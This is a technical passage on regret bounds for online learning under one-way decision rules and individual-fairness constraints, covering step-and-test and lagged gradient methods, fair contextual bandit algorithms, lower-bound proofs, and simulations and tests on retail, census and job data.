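The learner stops when it detects that it has passed the peak, but it can't return to the better level below. The algorithm works because the level where it stops is only slightly too high. One step earlier, the decline was too small to detect, and a Lipschitz curve can't fall far in a single step.

The best values of K and m balance three losses. The peak may lie between two grid levels, and the learner may stop one step too late, so it can lose on the order of 1/K per round, or T/K in total. The climb takes up to about mK rounds, each of which may lose a constant amount. The average of m observations estimates the mean only to within about 1/√m, so the learner may miss a decline of that size and lose about T/√m in total.

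The loss from the grid equals the loss from undetected declines when m = K². The loss from the climb is then K³, which equals T/K when K = T^(1/4). The step size is therefore T^(−1/4), the learner spends √T rounds on each level, and regret is of order T^(3/4), up to a factor of √(log T). For a million decisions, the learner climbs 31 steps of about 0.032 and spends 1,000 rounds on each level.

A learner that can return to earlier levels has lower regret. It can treat the K levels as separate options, which gives regret of order √(KT) from learning and T/K from the grid. These are equal at K = T^(1/3), so regret is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. For a million decisions, that is 10,000, compared with 31,600 for the one-way learner. The difference arises because the one-way learner has to test every level thoroughly on its way up, including levels far below the peak, while a learner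 that can go back can drop a poor level after a few trials and return to it if later evidence favours it.

The constants in Chen's upper bound are large. If the curve has c = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the bound for a million decisions is more than a million, which any learner satisfies. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is about 350,000. Chen also simulated random tent-shaped curves over horizons of 1,000 to 101,000 rounds. Ordinary UCB, which may lower its decisions, had far lower regret than any one-way method. UCB with the added rule that decisions never fall had more than three times the regret of the step-and-test algorithm.

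### Why no one-way learner can do better than T^(3/4)

Chen proves that every one-way learner has regret of at least T^(3/4)/32 on some Lipschitz curve with one peak. The proof uses K = T^(1/4) tent-shaped curves whose peaks are 1/K apart. Each curve follows f(x) = x up to its peak, then falls at the same rate.

Suppose the learner reaches the section of the ladder that contains the peak of curve i. Utility is about to fall if curve i is the true one, but it will keep rising if the true curve is the one with the highest peak. The two curves differ by at most 1/K within this section, so the learner needs about K² = √T observations to tell them apart.

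If the learner takes that many observations in every section of the lower half, it spends about K³/2 rounds there. If the curve with the highest peak is the true one, it loses about 1/2 or more in each of those rounds, for a total of order T^(3/4). If it takes too few observations in some section, it will probably also leave that section when the peak is there. Because it can't go back, it then loses at least 1/(2K) in every remaining round, which again totals order T^(3/4).

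The proof depends on the one-way rule. The learner cannot observe a section again after leaving it, so all its evidence about that section comes from one uninterrupted visit.

### Curves with two peaks or a sudden drop

Chen's T/4 lower bound on regret uses two utility curves and doesn't assume a single peak. The curves are identical up to x = 0.5, where they have already fallen well below an earlier peak. After that, one stays low and the other rises to a higher peak. The learner can't tell which curve is the true one until it has passed x = 0.5, and by then it can't return to the first peak.

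According to *Markdown Pricing Under an Unknown Parametric Demand Model* (2023), the Lipschitz assumption cannot be dropped either. Suppose a company may only raise its price, and every customer will pay up to the same limit, which is either 0.5 or 1. Revenue per customer equals the price up to this limit and is zero above it, so the curve has a single peak but then drops suddenly. Up to a price of 0.5, the company sees the same sales in both cases. Once it goes higher, it loses 0.5 per customer from then on if the limit is 0.5, but until then it loses at least 0.5 per customer if the limit is 1. Over T customers, the two regrets add up to at least T/2, so one of them is at least T/4.

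### When the seller knows the form of the demand curve

Sellers often assume that demand follows a formula with a few unknown numbers, such as a straight line, which can greatly reduce regret. Suppose each customer buys at price p with probability 1 − θp, and the seller knows this formula but not θ, which lies between 0.5 and 0.8. Expected revenue per customer is p(1 − θp), and the best price is 1/(2θ), between 0.625 and 1. Each customer's choice gives information about θ at any price, so after t customers the seller can estimate the best price to within about 1/√t.

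A seller that may move its price both ways charges the estimated best price. Near a rounded peak, a price that is off by h loses only about h², so the loss is of order 1/t for customer t and of order log T in total. A seller that may only cut its price has to avoid going too low, because it can't raise the price again. It can charge the highest price that is still plausible, which is too high by at most about √(log T / t). The loss for customer t is then of order log T / t, and the total is at most of order log² T. Even this seller loses far less than it would with a general Lipschitz curve.

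If both the slope and the starting level of the demand line are unknown, the seller learns nothing about the slope from a single price. It has to try at least two prices and move carefully from one to the next. Salem, Gupta and Kamble developed a method for this.

### Fairness at the time of decision

Salem and colleagues start from fairness at the time of decision, a requirement that extends fairness-in-hindsight beyond the Lipschitz condition to any rule that compares the decisions for different people or groups. Each new decision must satisfy the rule from the recipient's point of view, compared with every earlier decision but not with later ones.

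For example, suppose adults must pay at least as much as young customers, but at most $5 more. A firm charges young customers $8 and adults $12. If it cuts the youth price to $6, it must also cut the adult price to $11 or less, and it can never raise either price again.

In this model, each of N groups receives a decision in every period, and higher decisions are better for every group. Group i's decision can be at most a fixed slack s(i, j) below the highest decision group j has received so far. A group's slack with itself is zero, so its decision can never fall. The slack from i to j can differ from the slack from j to i, as in the pricing example. The learner sees a noisy payoff for each group, and its benchmark is the best fixed set of decisions that satisfies the rule.

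Salem and colleagues also make stronger assumptions about the utility curves than Chen does. They assume that the slope of each curve falls by at least α and at most β for every unit increase in the decision, where α and β are positive numbers that the learner knows. The lower limit is called strong concavity (strong convexity for costs), and the upper limit is called smoothness. They also assume that the peak lies above the lowest allowed decision.

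### Estimating the slope from two rising decisions

If the utility curve is smooth, its slope can fall by at most β per unit increase in the decision. The slope is zero at the peak, so if the slope at some decision is g, the peak is at least g/β away. A learner that could see the slope could therefore move up by g/β each time and never pass the peak.

But the learner sees only payoffs. Gupta, Kamble and Salem explain how to get around this in the Mathematical Optimization Society's *OPTIMA106* (2023), a newsletter. Without noise, the procedure, called Lagged Gradient Descent, is as follows:

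1. Try the decision x − δ and then x, where δ is a small distance called the lag.
2. Divide the increase in payoff by δ. The result, g, is the average slope between the two decisions.
3. Compute the next decision, x − δ + g/β. The learner moves from the lower decision, because the slope there is at least g. Moving from x could overshoot, because the slope at x is less than g.
4. If g/β is slightly more than 2δ, go back to step 1 with the new decision. Otherwise, stay at x for good, because the next pair of trials might require a decision below x.

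Suppose the mean utility falls by half the squared distance from a peak at 0.6, and β is 2. With a lag of 0.1, the learner tries 0, 0.1, 0.175 and 0.275, then stays there, 0.325 below the peak. It loses 0.053 in each remaining round, or about 53,000 over a million rounds. With a lag of 0.02, it reaches 0.536 and loses about 2,000. A lag of T^(−1/2) keeps total regret constant for any horizon T, which is also possible without the one-way rule.

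### Noise, and a lag that shrinks near the peak

With noisy payoffs, the learner has to repeat each decision until its estimate of g reliably lies between the slopes at the two decisions. These slopes may differ by as little as αδ, so the estimate must be accurate to about that amount. Since g is a difference in payoffs divided by δ, the average payoffs must be accurate to about αδ², which takes on the order of 1/(α²δ⁴) observations, times a logarithmic factor. Leaving out constants, a lag of 0.1 requires 10,000 observations per decision, and a lag of 0.02 requires over six million.

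With a fixed lag δ, the learner loses about 1/δ⁴ while climbing toward the peak of the utility curve. It then stops within about δ of the peak and loses about δ² per round, or Tδ² over T rounds. The two losses are equal when δ = T^(−1/6), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). For a million decisions, δ is 0.1 and each loss is about 10,000.

Salem and colleagues reduce this by starting with a large lag and shrinking it only when the learner can no longer move. At distance h from the peak, the learner uses a lag of about h and needs about 1/h⁴ observations. Each loses about h², for a total of about 1/h². This total grows as h shrinks, and the learner runs out of rounds when 1/h⁴ reaches T. At that point h is T^(−1/4) and the loss is √T. The earlier stages, with larger lags, add little to this.

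Trying x rules out all lower decisions, so the learner must approach x from below and choose its lag before it tries x. Suppose x is 0.5, the lag is 0.2, and the learner halves the lag when necessary. It tries 0.3 and then 0.4. If the slope between them is steep enough, it goes on to 0.5. If not, it tries 0.45, then 0.475, and so on, until the lag is small enough for the slope it finds.

This algorithm, Adaptive Lagged Gradient Descent, has regret of order at most √T · log² T. The article in the newsletter of the Mathematical Optimization Society cites a 2013 result by Ohad Shamir that no learner can have regret of lower order than √T on curves of this kind, even if it may move in both directions. The one-way rule therefore increases regret by at most logarithmic factors. These still matter in practice, since log² T is about 191 for a million decisions.

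### Two groups, and more than two

With two groups, a learner may have to raise one group's decision in order to raise the other's. In Salem and colleagues' method, the learner raises the two decisions in turn until each has either reached its peak or gone as far above the other as the slack allows. If one group is at its peak and holds the other back, the learner raises both decisions together, keeping the difference between them fixed.

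In their simulation, a decision x costs one group a loss of (x − 0.6)²/0.36 and the other a loss of (x − 0.1)²/0.81. Suppose there is no noise and the two decisions may differ by at most 0.2. The learner raises the first group's decision to 0.2, the second's to 0.1, where its loss is zero, and then the first's to 0.3. It then raises both together to about 0.51 and 0.31, beyond which the second group's loss would grow faster than the first group's would shrink.

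While the algorithm experiments on one group, the other stays at a poor decision. To limit the resulting loss, the algorithm switches groups once the current group's lag falls below the other's. It stops adjusting a group separately once that group's slope is about T^(−1/4). With these two rules, regret for two groups is again of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

For more groups, an earlier version of the paper uses a simpler algorithm with a fixed lag and proves regret of order N³ · T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is ten million for ten groups and a million periods. If no decision loses more than 1, no learner's regret can exceed ten million anyway, so the bound is useful only for longer horizons or fewer groups. Salem and colleagues conjectured that a changing lag would give regret of order √T for any number of groups. Salem's doctoral dissertation, *Online Learning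 with a View toward Fairness* (2023), still lists optimal regret for one and two groups and only sublinear regret for more.

*Operations Research* accepted the paper by Salem and colleagues in April 2025 and printed it in its March–April 2026 issue. The published version replaces strong convexity with a weaker condition, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. For utility, this means the shortfall from the best value is at most a constant times the square of the slope. A curve with a flat top can satisfy this without being strongly concave. The abstract gives a rate of √T, up to logarithmic factors, for smooth convex costs that meet the condition. It does not specify how many groups this holds for or mention the conjecture, so it does not show that the conjecture has been settled.

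### Tests on retail prices

Salem and colleagues also tested the single-group method on sales records from a British online retailer. They could estimate a demand curve for 35 of the 37 products with at least 1,000 records. For each product, they fitted a straight line relating price to quantity sold, which explained 65% of the variation on average. They then simulated revenues from these lines, scaled them to run from 0 to 1, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.4.

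Over 3,000 rounds, the new algorithm never reversed direction, while UCB with 15 price levels and a gradient-based algorithm by Elad Hazan and Kfir Levy did so about equally often, UCB mostly in the early rounds. But the number of observations in the theorem was too large for a horizon this short, so the test used a number reduced by an adjustment factor. The test also provides little evidence about whether real revenue curves have the right shape, because it used a straight demand line, which always produces a smooth, strongly concave revenue curve.

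### Pricing rules that compare groups without a one-way rule

Some pricing papers limit differences between customers in other ways. Cohen and colleagues (2025), cited by Xue and colleagues, consider fairness in both prices and demand. A 2026 paper limits relative price differences between groups when the form of the demand curve is unknown. Another 2026 paper requires similar prices for customers with similar baseline utilities, and works out the best fair prices and the regret of learning demand.

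If a rule limits only the differences between groups' prices within one period, the seller can still reverse a mistake by changing several prices together. When the limits are fixed amounts known in advance, the set of fair prices is convex. If revenue curves are also smooth and strongly concave, general methods from 2013 and 2014 that Gupta, Kamble and Salem cite have regret of order √T against the best fair prices, up to logarithmic factors. The limits reduce what the seller can earn but do not change how fast this regret grows with T.

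### How the shape of the curve determines the rate

The table gives the rates for a single group, without logarithmic factors in the first three rows.

| What the learner knows about the utility curve | Decisions may move both ways | Decisions may only rise |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | T^(2/3) | T |
| Lipschitz, one peak | T^(2/3) | T^(3/4) |
| Smooth and strongly concave, peak above the lowest decision | √T | √T |
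| Known except for one number, which every decision helps to reveal | log T | at most log² T |

The one-way rule raises the order of regret for a tent-shaped curve but not for a rounded one. On the tent, the slope stays the same right up to the peak, so the learner can't tell when the peak is near and has to test carefully at every level, including levels where it loses a lot. On the rounded curve, a steep slope shows that the peak is still far away, so the learner can take large steps and needs many observations only near the peak, where each one loses little.

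Salem and colleagues suggest that letting decisions fall by a small fixed amount might improve the rate for curves known only to have one peak. Chen leaves open how to combine a one-way rule with information about individuals, which matters for clinical trials that match doses to patients.

A rounded curve does not help enough if the lowest decision may be the best one. Suppose the mean utility is either x − x²/2, which peaks at 1, or −x − x²/2, which peaks at −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Both curves are smooth and strongly concave, but −1 is outside the allowed range, so the best allowed decision under the second curve is 0. The curves differ by 2x at decision x, so small decisions give little information about which is true, as in the two-model example of Gupta and Kamble. If the second curve is true, a learner that has risen to x loses at least x on every later person.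 The calculation used for the two-model example then gives worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3). A lender faces this problem whenever refusal may be the best decision for some type of applicant.

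## 2026: similar chances for similar people across a whole population

Research on one-way rules, which compare decisions made at different times, mostly deals with one type of person or a few groups. In November 2026, Xue and colleagues applied the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues to a population in which every person may be different. The learner's rule must give similar people similar chances in every round, including people who have not yet arrived.

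### One fair rule for all possible people

One person arrives in each round. Their context x consists of d features, each between 0 and 1. The learner chooses between two options, such as giving a patient a treatment or withholding it, and sees the payoff of the option it chose. The expected payoff of each option is an unknown linear function of the features.

Let Δ(x) be the expected payoff of option 1 minus that of option 2. The contexts where Δ(x) is zero form a flat border. Without a fairness rule, the best policy always chooses option 1 where Δ(x) is positive and option 2 where it is negative. Two loan applicants with nearly identical finances can therefore fall on opposite sides of the border, giving one a 100% chance of option 1 and the other a 0% chance.

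Let p(x) be the probability of option 1 for a person with context x. Xue and colleagues require that the probabilities for any two possible contexts x and x′ differ by at most L times the distance ‖x − x′‖, where L corresponds to the earlier constant K. In their lower bound and experiments, ‖x − x′‖ is the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in the individual features.

Unlike the within-round condition of Gillen and colleagues, this condition covers every possible context, so it has an effect even when people arrive one at a time. It applies to the chances of receiving each treatment, so two identical patients may still receive different treatments.

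The learner may replace its rule between rounds, and the new rule need not resemble the old one, so identical people who arrive at different times may still have very different chances. Xue and colleagues leave fairness over time to future work.

### The permanent gap between the two benchmarks

The condition reduces earnings even for a learner that knows all the payoffs. Take a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a payoff gap of Δ(x) = x − 1/2. The unconstrained benchmark chooses option 1 whenever x is above 1/2. For L of at least 1, the best fair rule is

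p(x) = 1/2 + L(x − 1/2), cut off at 0 and 1.

With L = 2, a person at 0.5 has a 50% chance, a person at 0.6 has a 70% chance, and everyone at 0.75 or above has a 100% chance. The person at 0.6 gets the worse option 30% of the time and loses 0.1 each time, an average loss of 0.03.

A person at distance t from the border gets the worse option with probability 1/2 − Lt when t is below 1/(2L), and each such mistake loses t. Adding up t · (1/2 − Lt) over both sides of the border gives an average loss of 1/(24L²) per decision when L is at least 1. When L is below 1, the fair rule's probabilities never reach 0 or 1, and the average loss is 1/8 − L/12.

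| L | Loss per decision | Loss over a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 125,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 83,300 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 41,700 |
| 2 | 0.0104 | 10,400 |
| 4 | 0.0026 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 420 |

With L = 0, the learner gains nothing from knowing x. Once L exceeds 1, doubling it cuts the loss to a quarter but lets the chances of two similar people differ by twice as much.

Xue and colleagues prove that the loss is of order 1/L² for any number of features, if L is large enough. Their argument starts from the fact that the best fair rule always picks the better option for people further than 1/L from the border. Suppose a rule gave such a person, on the side where option 1 is better, less than a 100% chance of option 1. The learner could then raise that chance for the people around them, by an amount that falls off at slope L and reaches zero before the border. The new rule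 would still be fair and would raise the chance of option 1 only for people who should get it, so the old rule was not the best.

The fair rule therefore loses only on people within 1/L of the border. They make up a share of order 1/L of the population, and the gap between the options is at most of order 1/L for each of them, so the loss is at most of order 1/L². No fair rule can avoid a loss of this order, because the chance of option 1 can rise from 0 to 1 only over a distance of at least 1/L.

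The lower bound on the loss requires some people to be close to the border. Xue and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the density of contexts stays above a fixed positive value and that the border passes through the interior of the context space. Without people near the border, the loss can vanish. In Gupta and Kamble's earlier lending example, the two types of applicant are at distance 1, so with K = 1 the bank can lend 0 to one type and 1 to the other with no loss.

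### Linear regret against one benchmark, sublinear against the other

Xue and colleagues measure regret against the best fair rule. With one feature, their algorithm's regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Regret against the unconstrained benchmark also includes the permanent gap. For the one-feature example with L = 2, the table compares this gap to the learning regret, leaving out the constants in the regret.

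| Decisions | Gap between the benchmarks | √T |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 104 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,400 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10,400,000 | 31,600 |

Regret grows linearly against the unconstrained benchmark and sublinearly against the fair one. After about 9,000 decisions, the permanent gap between the two benchmarks is as large as √T, and from then on better learning can remove only the smaller part of the loss.

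### Why the learner must know who is near the border

A learner without a fairness rule only needs to find the border. It doesn't need to know how many people are on each side, because the best choice for one person doesn't affect the others. Under the Lipschitz condition, the chance given to a person just above the border limits the chance given to a person just below it, so the best rule depends on how many people there are of each kind.

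In the example with L = 2, suppose that 60% of people are above 1/2 and 40% below, evenly spread on each side. Mistakes above the border now affect more people, so the best chance at the border rises from 50% to about 55%. A learner that keeps the chance there at 50% loses about 0.0003 per decision, or about 315 over a million decisions.

With L = 0.5, small differences in the population matter more. If people are spread evenly, every rule of the form c + 0.5 · (x − 1/2) with c between 0.25 and 0.75 earns the same, because raising everybody's chance by the same amount gains as much above the border as it loses below. The best c is about 0.75 if 51% of people are above the border and about 0.25 if 51% are below. A learner that picks the wrong one loses about 0.0025 per decision, or 2,500 over a million decisions, and it takes data on thousands of people to tell 51% from 49%.

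The learner needs this information even if it knows the payoffs exactly. But it sees the context of everyone who arrives, so it gets the information whichever option it chooses. Bandit feedback therefore doesn't cause this part of the regret, which would remain even if the learner saw the outcomes of both options.

### Filling in the rule from its values at the border

With more than one feature, the border is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional surface. The mix of people just above and just below it may vary from place to place, so the best chance may vary along the border as well. Xue and colleagues show that the learner only has to find these chances. Once it has fixed a fair chance q(h) for every point h on the border, the best fair rule for everyone else follows:

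- Where option 1 is better, p(x) is the smallest value of q(h) + L · ‖x − h‖ over all border points h, but at most 1.
- Where option 2 is better, p(x) is the largest value of q(h) − L · ‖x − h‖, but at least 0.

Any fair rule with the same values on the border must stay between these two expressions. The construction uses the higher one where a higher chance gives more utility and the lower one where a lower chance gives more, so no such rule does better for anyone.

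The combined rule is also fair to two people on opposite sides of the border. The straight line between them crosses the border at some point h. The first person's chance is at most L times their distance from h above q(h), and the second person's is at most L times their distance from h below it. These two distances add up to the distance between the two people, so their chances differ by at most L times that distance, as the condition requires.

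This reduces the problem from a function of d features to a function on a surface with d − 1 dimensions. The argument relies on a single border. With more than two options, each pair has its own border, and Xue and colleagues leave that case open.

### A greedy algorithm that explores because it is fair

The main algorithm is greedy, meaning that it acts on its current estimates and, after an opening phase, does not experiment on purpose:

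1. For an opening phase with a length of order √(T log T), give everyone a chance of 1/2.
2. Estimate the payoff function of each option by regression, and from these the gap and the border.
3. Find the fair chances for the people seen so far that would have earned the most according to the estimated gaps. This is a linear program with one variable per person and one constraint per pair.
4. Extend these chances to the estimated border, and from there to all contexts as described above.
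5. Use the resulting rule until the number of rounds has doubled, then go back to step 2.

Xue and colleagues prove that, given the estimated payoffs, the final rule from steps 3 and 4 earns as much on the observed people as any fair rule could. Every rule the algorithm uses satisfies the fairness condition exactly, even if the estimates are wrong.

The fairness rule also forces this greedy learner to explore, which keeps it from getting stuck on an early mistake. The chance of option 1 has to rise gradually across the border, so the learner always tries both options on a varied set of people in that region. When contexts are spread over the whole space, this gives it enough data to keep improving both estimates. Earlier fairness rules slowed exploration or increased its regret.

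The algorithm must know the horizon T to set the length of the opening phase. This is a smaller problem than under fairness-in-hindsight, because a learner can restart with a longer horizon and give everyone a chance of 1/2 again without breaking any rule.

A million decisions need at most 20 updates, but an update based on half a million past decisions involves a linear program with about 125 billion pairs of people to compare. Applying the rule is also difficult because, for a person on the side where option 2 is better, Xue and colleagues compute the chance with a mixed-integer program, a kind of optimisation problem that can be slow to solve.

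### An optimistic algorithm for uneven populations

The greedy algorithm can fail if nobody is near the border. Suppose everyone belongs to one of two clusters that are far apart. A fair rule may then give option 1 to everyone in one cluster and option 2 to everyone in the other, so the learner gets no further information about how each cluster would do with the option it isn't given.

For such cases, Xue and colleagues propose an algorithm that works like UCB. It keeps a confidence region for each option's payoff function and follows the fair rule that would earn the most if the true payoffs were the most favourable ones in these regions. The standard ellipsoid regions would make this search hard, so Xue and colleagues replace each with a slightly larger shape that has 2(d + 1) corners, and prove that the most favourable case is always at a pair of corners. The learner therefore solves one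 linear program for each of the 4(d + 1)² pairs, or 100 per update for four features.

This algorithm allows discrete features, such as occupation, and mixtures of discrete and continuous features. Its regret is of the same order as the greedy algorithm's.

### Regret for different numbers of features

Both algorithms have regret against the fair benchmark of order

- √T for up to three features, and
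- T^((d−2)/(d−1)) for four or more,

up to logarithmic factors, for any fixed L. The exponent comes from estimating the chances on the border. From n people, a learner can find the best Lipschitz function on a surface of d − 1 dimensions only to within an average loss of about n^(−1/(d−1)) per decision, once d − 1 is at least 3. Adding this up over T decisions gives the second rate. On a surface with fewer dimensions, the average loss is about 1/√n, which adds up to √T.

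| Features | Rate | Regret after a million decisions | Decisions until the average loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 3 | √T | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 6 | T^(4/5) | 63,100 | 10 billion |
| 12 | T^(10/11) | 285,000 | 10²² |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. With twelve features, regret is sublinear in theory, but the average loss shrinks too slowly for a lender ever to notice. A lender can learn faster by using fewer features, but then it ignores some of the information that distinguishes its applicants.

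### Why no fair learner can do better

Xue and colleagues prove that no fair learner can have regret of lower order than these rates, for the ℓ1 distance and any L between 0 and 1. In all their hard problems, the payoff gap is x₁ − 1/2, where x₁ is the first feature, and only the distribution of contexts is unknown.

With one feature, there are two possible populations. In both, half of the people are spread evenly and the rest belong to two narrow groups around 0.375 and 0.625. One group is slightly larger, and the learner doesn't know which. All chances should be higher if the upper group is larger and lower if the lower group is. When the groups' shares of the population differ by order 1/√T, the learner cannot reliably tell the two populations apart within T rounds. Its average loss is then of order 1/√T on at least one of them, or √T in total.

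For three or more features, the proof divides the border into many small cells, each containing two patches a short distance apart. Next to one patch, slightly more people are on the side where option 1 is better, and next to the other, slightly more are on the side where option 2 is better. The best fair rule raises the chances near the first patch and lowers them near the second, as far as the Lipschitz condition allows. The proof chooses at random which patch is which in each cell, so the learner can't infer anything about one cell from another.

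The cells have width w of order T^(−1/(d−1)), so about T · w^(d−1) people arrive near each one. That is a constant number, too few to tell which patch is which. The chances at the two patches can differ by at most about Lw, so the average loss is of order w and the total loss is of order T · w = T^((d−2)/(d−1)). With four features and a million decisions, ignoring constants, there are a million cells about 0.01 wide, and one person arrives near each.

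These populations look ordinary because, for three or more features, the density of contexts is within about 6% of uniform everywhere. But the result concerns only growth rates. For four features and L = 0.5, the constant in the proof is about 3 · 10^(−15), so the proof guarantees one unit of regret only after about 6 · 10²¹ decisions.

The proof also does not cover values of L of 1 or more. In the one-feature example with L = 2, the best chance at the border changes smoothly with the population, and choosing a slightly wrong value loses little. With L = 0.5, the best chance jumps from one end of its range to the other. Learning may therefore be easier for some larger values of L than the general rate suggests.

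### How much of the √T is due to fairness

Xue and colleagues attribute the √T term to the ordinary difficulty of learning linear payoffs from bandit feedback, and only the second, larger rate to fairness. For random contexts, this understates the effect of fairness. Goldenshluger and Zeevi prove in *A Linear Response Bandit Problem* that without a fairness rule, regret in a two-option problem with linear payoffs grows only like log T. Zhang and Wang find the same for their problem.

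The lower bound for one feature supports the same conclusion. Without the fairness rule, a learner that knows the payoffs has no regret, since it can choose the better option for everyone. With the rule, its regret is at least of order √T in the worst case. For populations spread over the whole space, fairness therefore probably causes most of the √T regret as well. The optimistic algorithm also covers populations in which many people are very close to the border, and for these, regret of order √T can occur without any fairness rule.

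### Simulations

Xue and colleagues ran the greedy algorithm on artificial data with one to four features, for horizons from 1,024 to 32,768 decisions. They did not test the optimistic algorithm. They also directly computed the permanent gap between the benchmarks, which fell with a slope close to −2 on logarithmic axes for L between 3 and 10, as expected for a loss of order 1/L².

They plotted regret against the horizon T on logarithmic axes, where the slope of the line is the exponent of T. In their standard designs, the slope was close to 1/2 even with four features, although the theoretical rate is T^(2/3). They suggest these designs are too easy. The populations are symmetric, so the best chance is 1/2 everywhere on the border, and the learner does not have to find a function that varies along it.

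The opening phase may also contribute to the slope. Its length grows from 186 rounds at the shortest horizon to 1,244 at the longest, which alone corresponds to a slope of about 0.55.

They then built a harder design with four features, one of which has only six possible values. They divided the space of the other three features into 64 cells. In one part of each cell, three of the six values are three times as common as the other three, and in a neighbouring part the ratio is reversed. The best chance therefore varies along the border. The slope was 0.645, close to 2/3.

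This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The longest horizon is only 32 times the shortest, and over that range logarithmic factors can noticeably shift a slope. The number of cells also stayed at 64, while the lower bound uses more and smaller cells as the horizon grows, so this one fixed design cannot show how the worst case grows.

### Tests on census and job data

Xue and colleagues also used two real datasets. The Adult data contain census records for 43,303 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The Jobs data contain records for 73,462 applicants, and the task is to predict whether a person is employed. In both, the options are the two possible predictions, and the reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise.

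After 32,768 decisions, a looser fairness condition gave higher accuracy. On the Adult data, 74.31% of all predictions were correct with L = 0.25 and 76.76% with L = 4. On the Jobs data, the figures were 54.01% and 57.47%. The looser condition therefore gave about 800 more correct predictions on the Adult data and about 1,130 more on the Jobs data. The figures are averages over 50 runs and include the opening phase, in which the learner guesses at random.

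The differences show that the fairness condition reduces performance on real data, but not by how much in total. Nobody knows the true payoff functions behind these records, so Xue and colleagues could not calculate regret against the best fair rule. They also report no accuracy for a learner without the condition. About three-quarters of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting a low income would be right about as often as these learners were.

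Accuracy also rose with the horizon, partly because the opening phase took up 18% of the shortest runs and only 4% of the longest.

The tests avoid two of the main difficulties of the theory. The records had 12 and 11 features, but Xue and colleagues compressed these into three combined scores before learning began, and three is the largest number of features for which regret still grows like √T. There are also only two possible answers, so a wrong prediction reveals the right one, whereas a bank that refuses a loan does not learn whether the refusal was right.

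The compression also determines who counts as similar. The original features include race and sex in the Adult data, and gender and a mental health indicator in the Jobs data. Differences in these features can increase the distance between two people, in which case the rule lets their chances differ more. The same algorithms would work with a metric that ignores such features, since Xue and colleagues note that their framework also allows distances that weight features differently.
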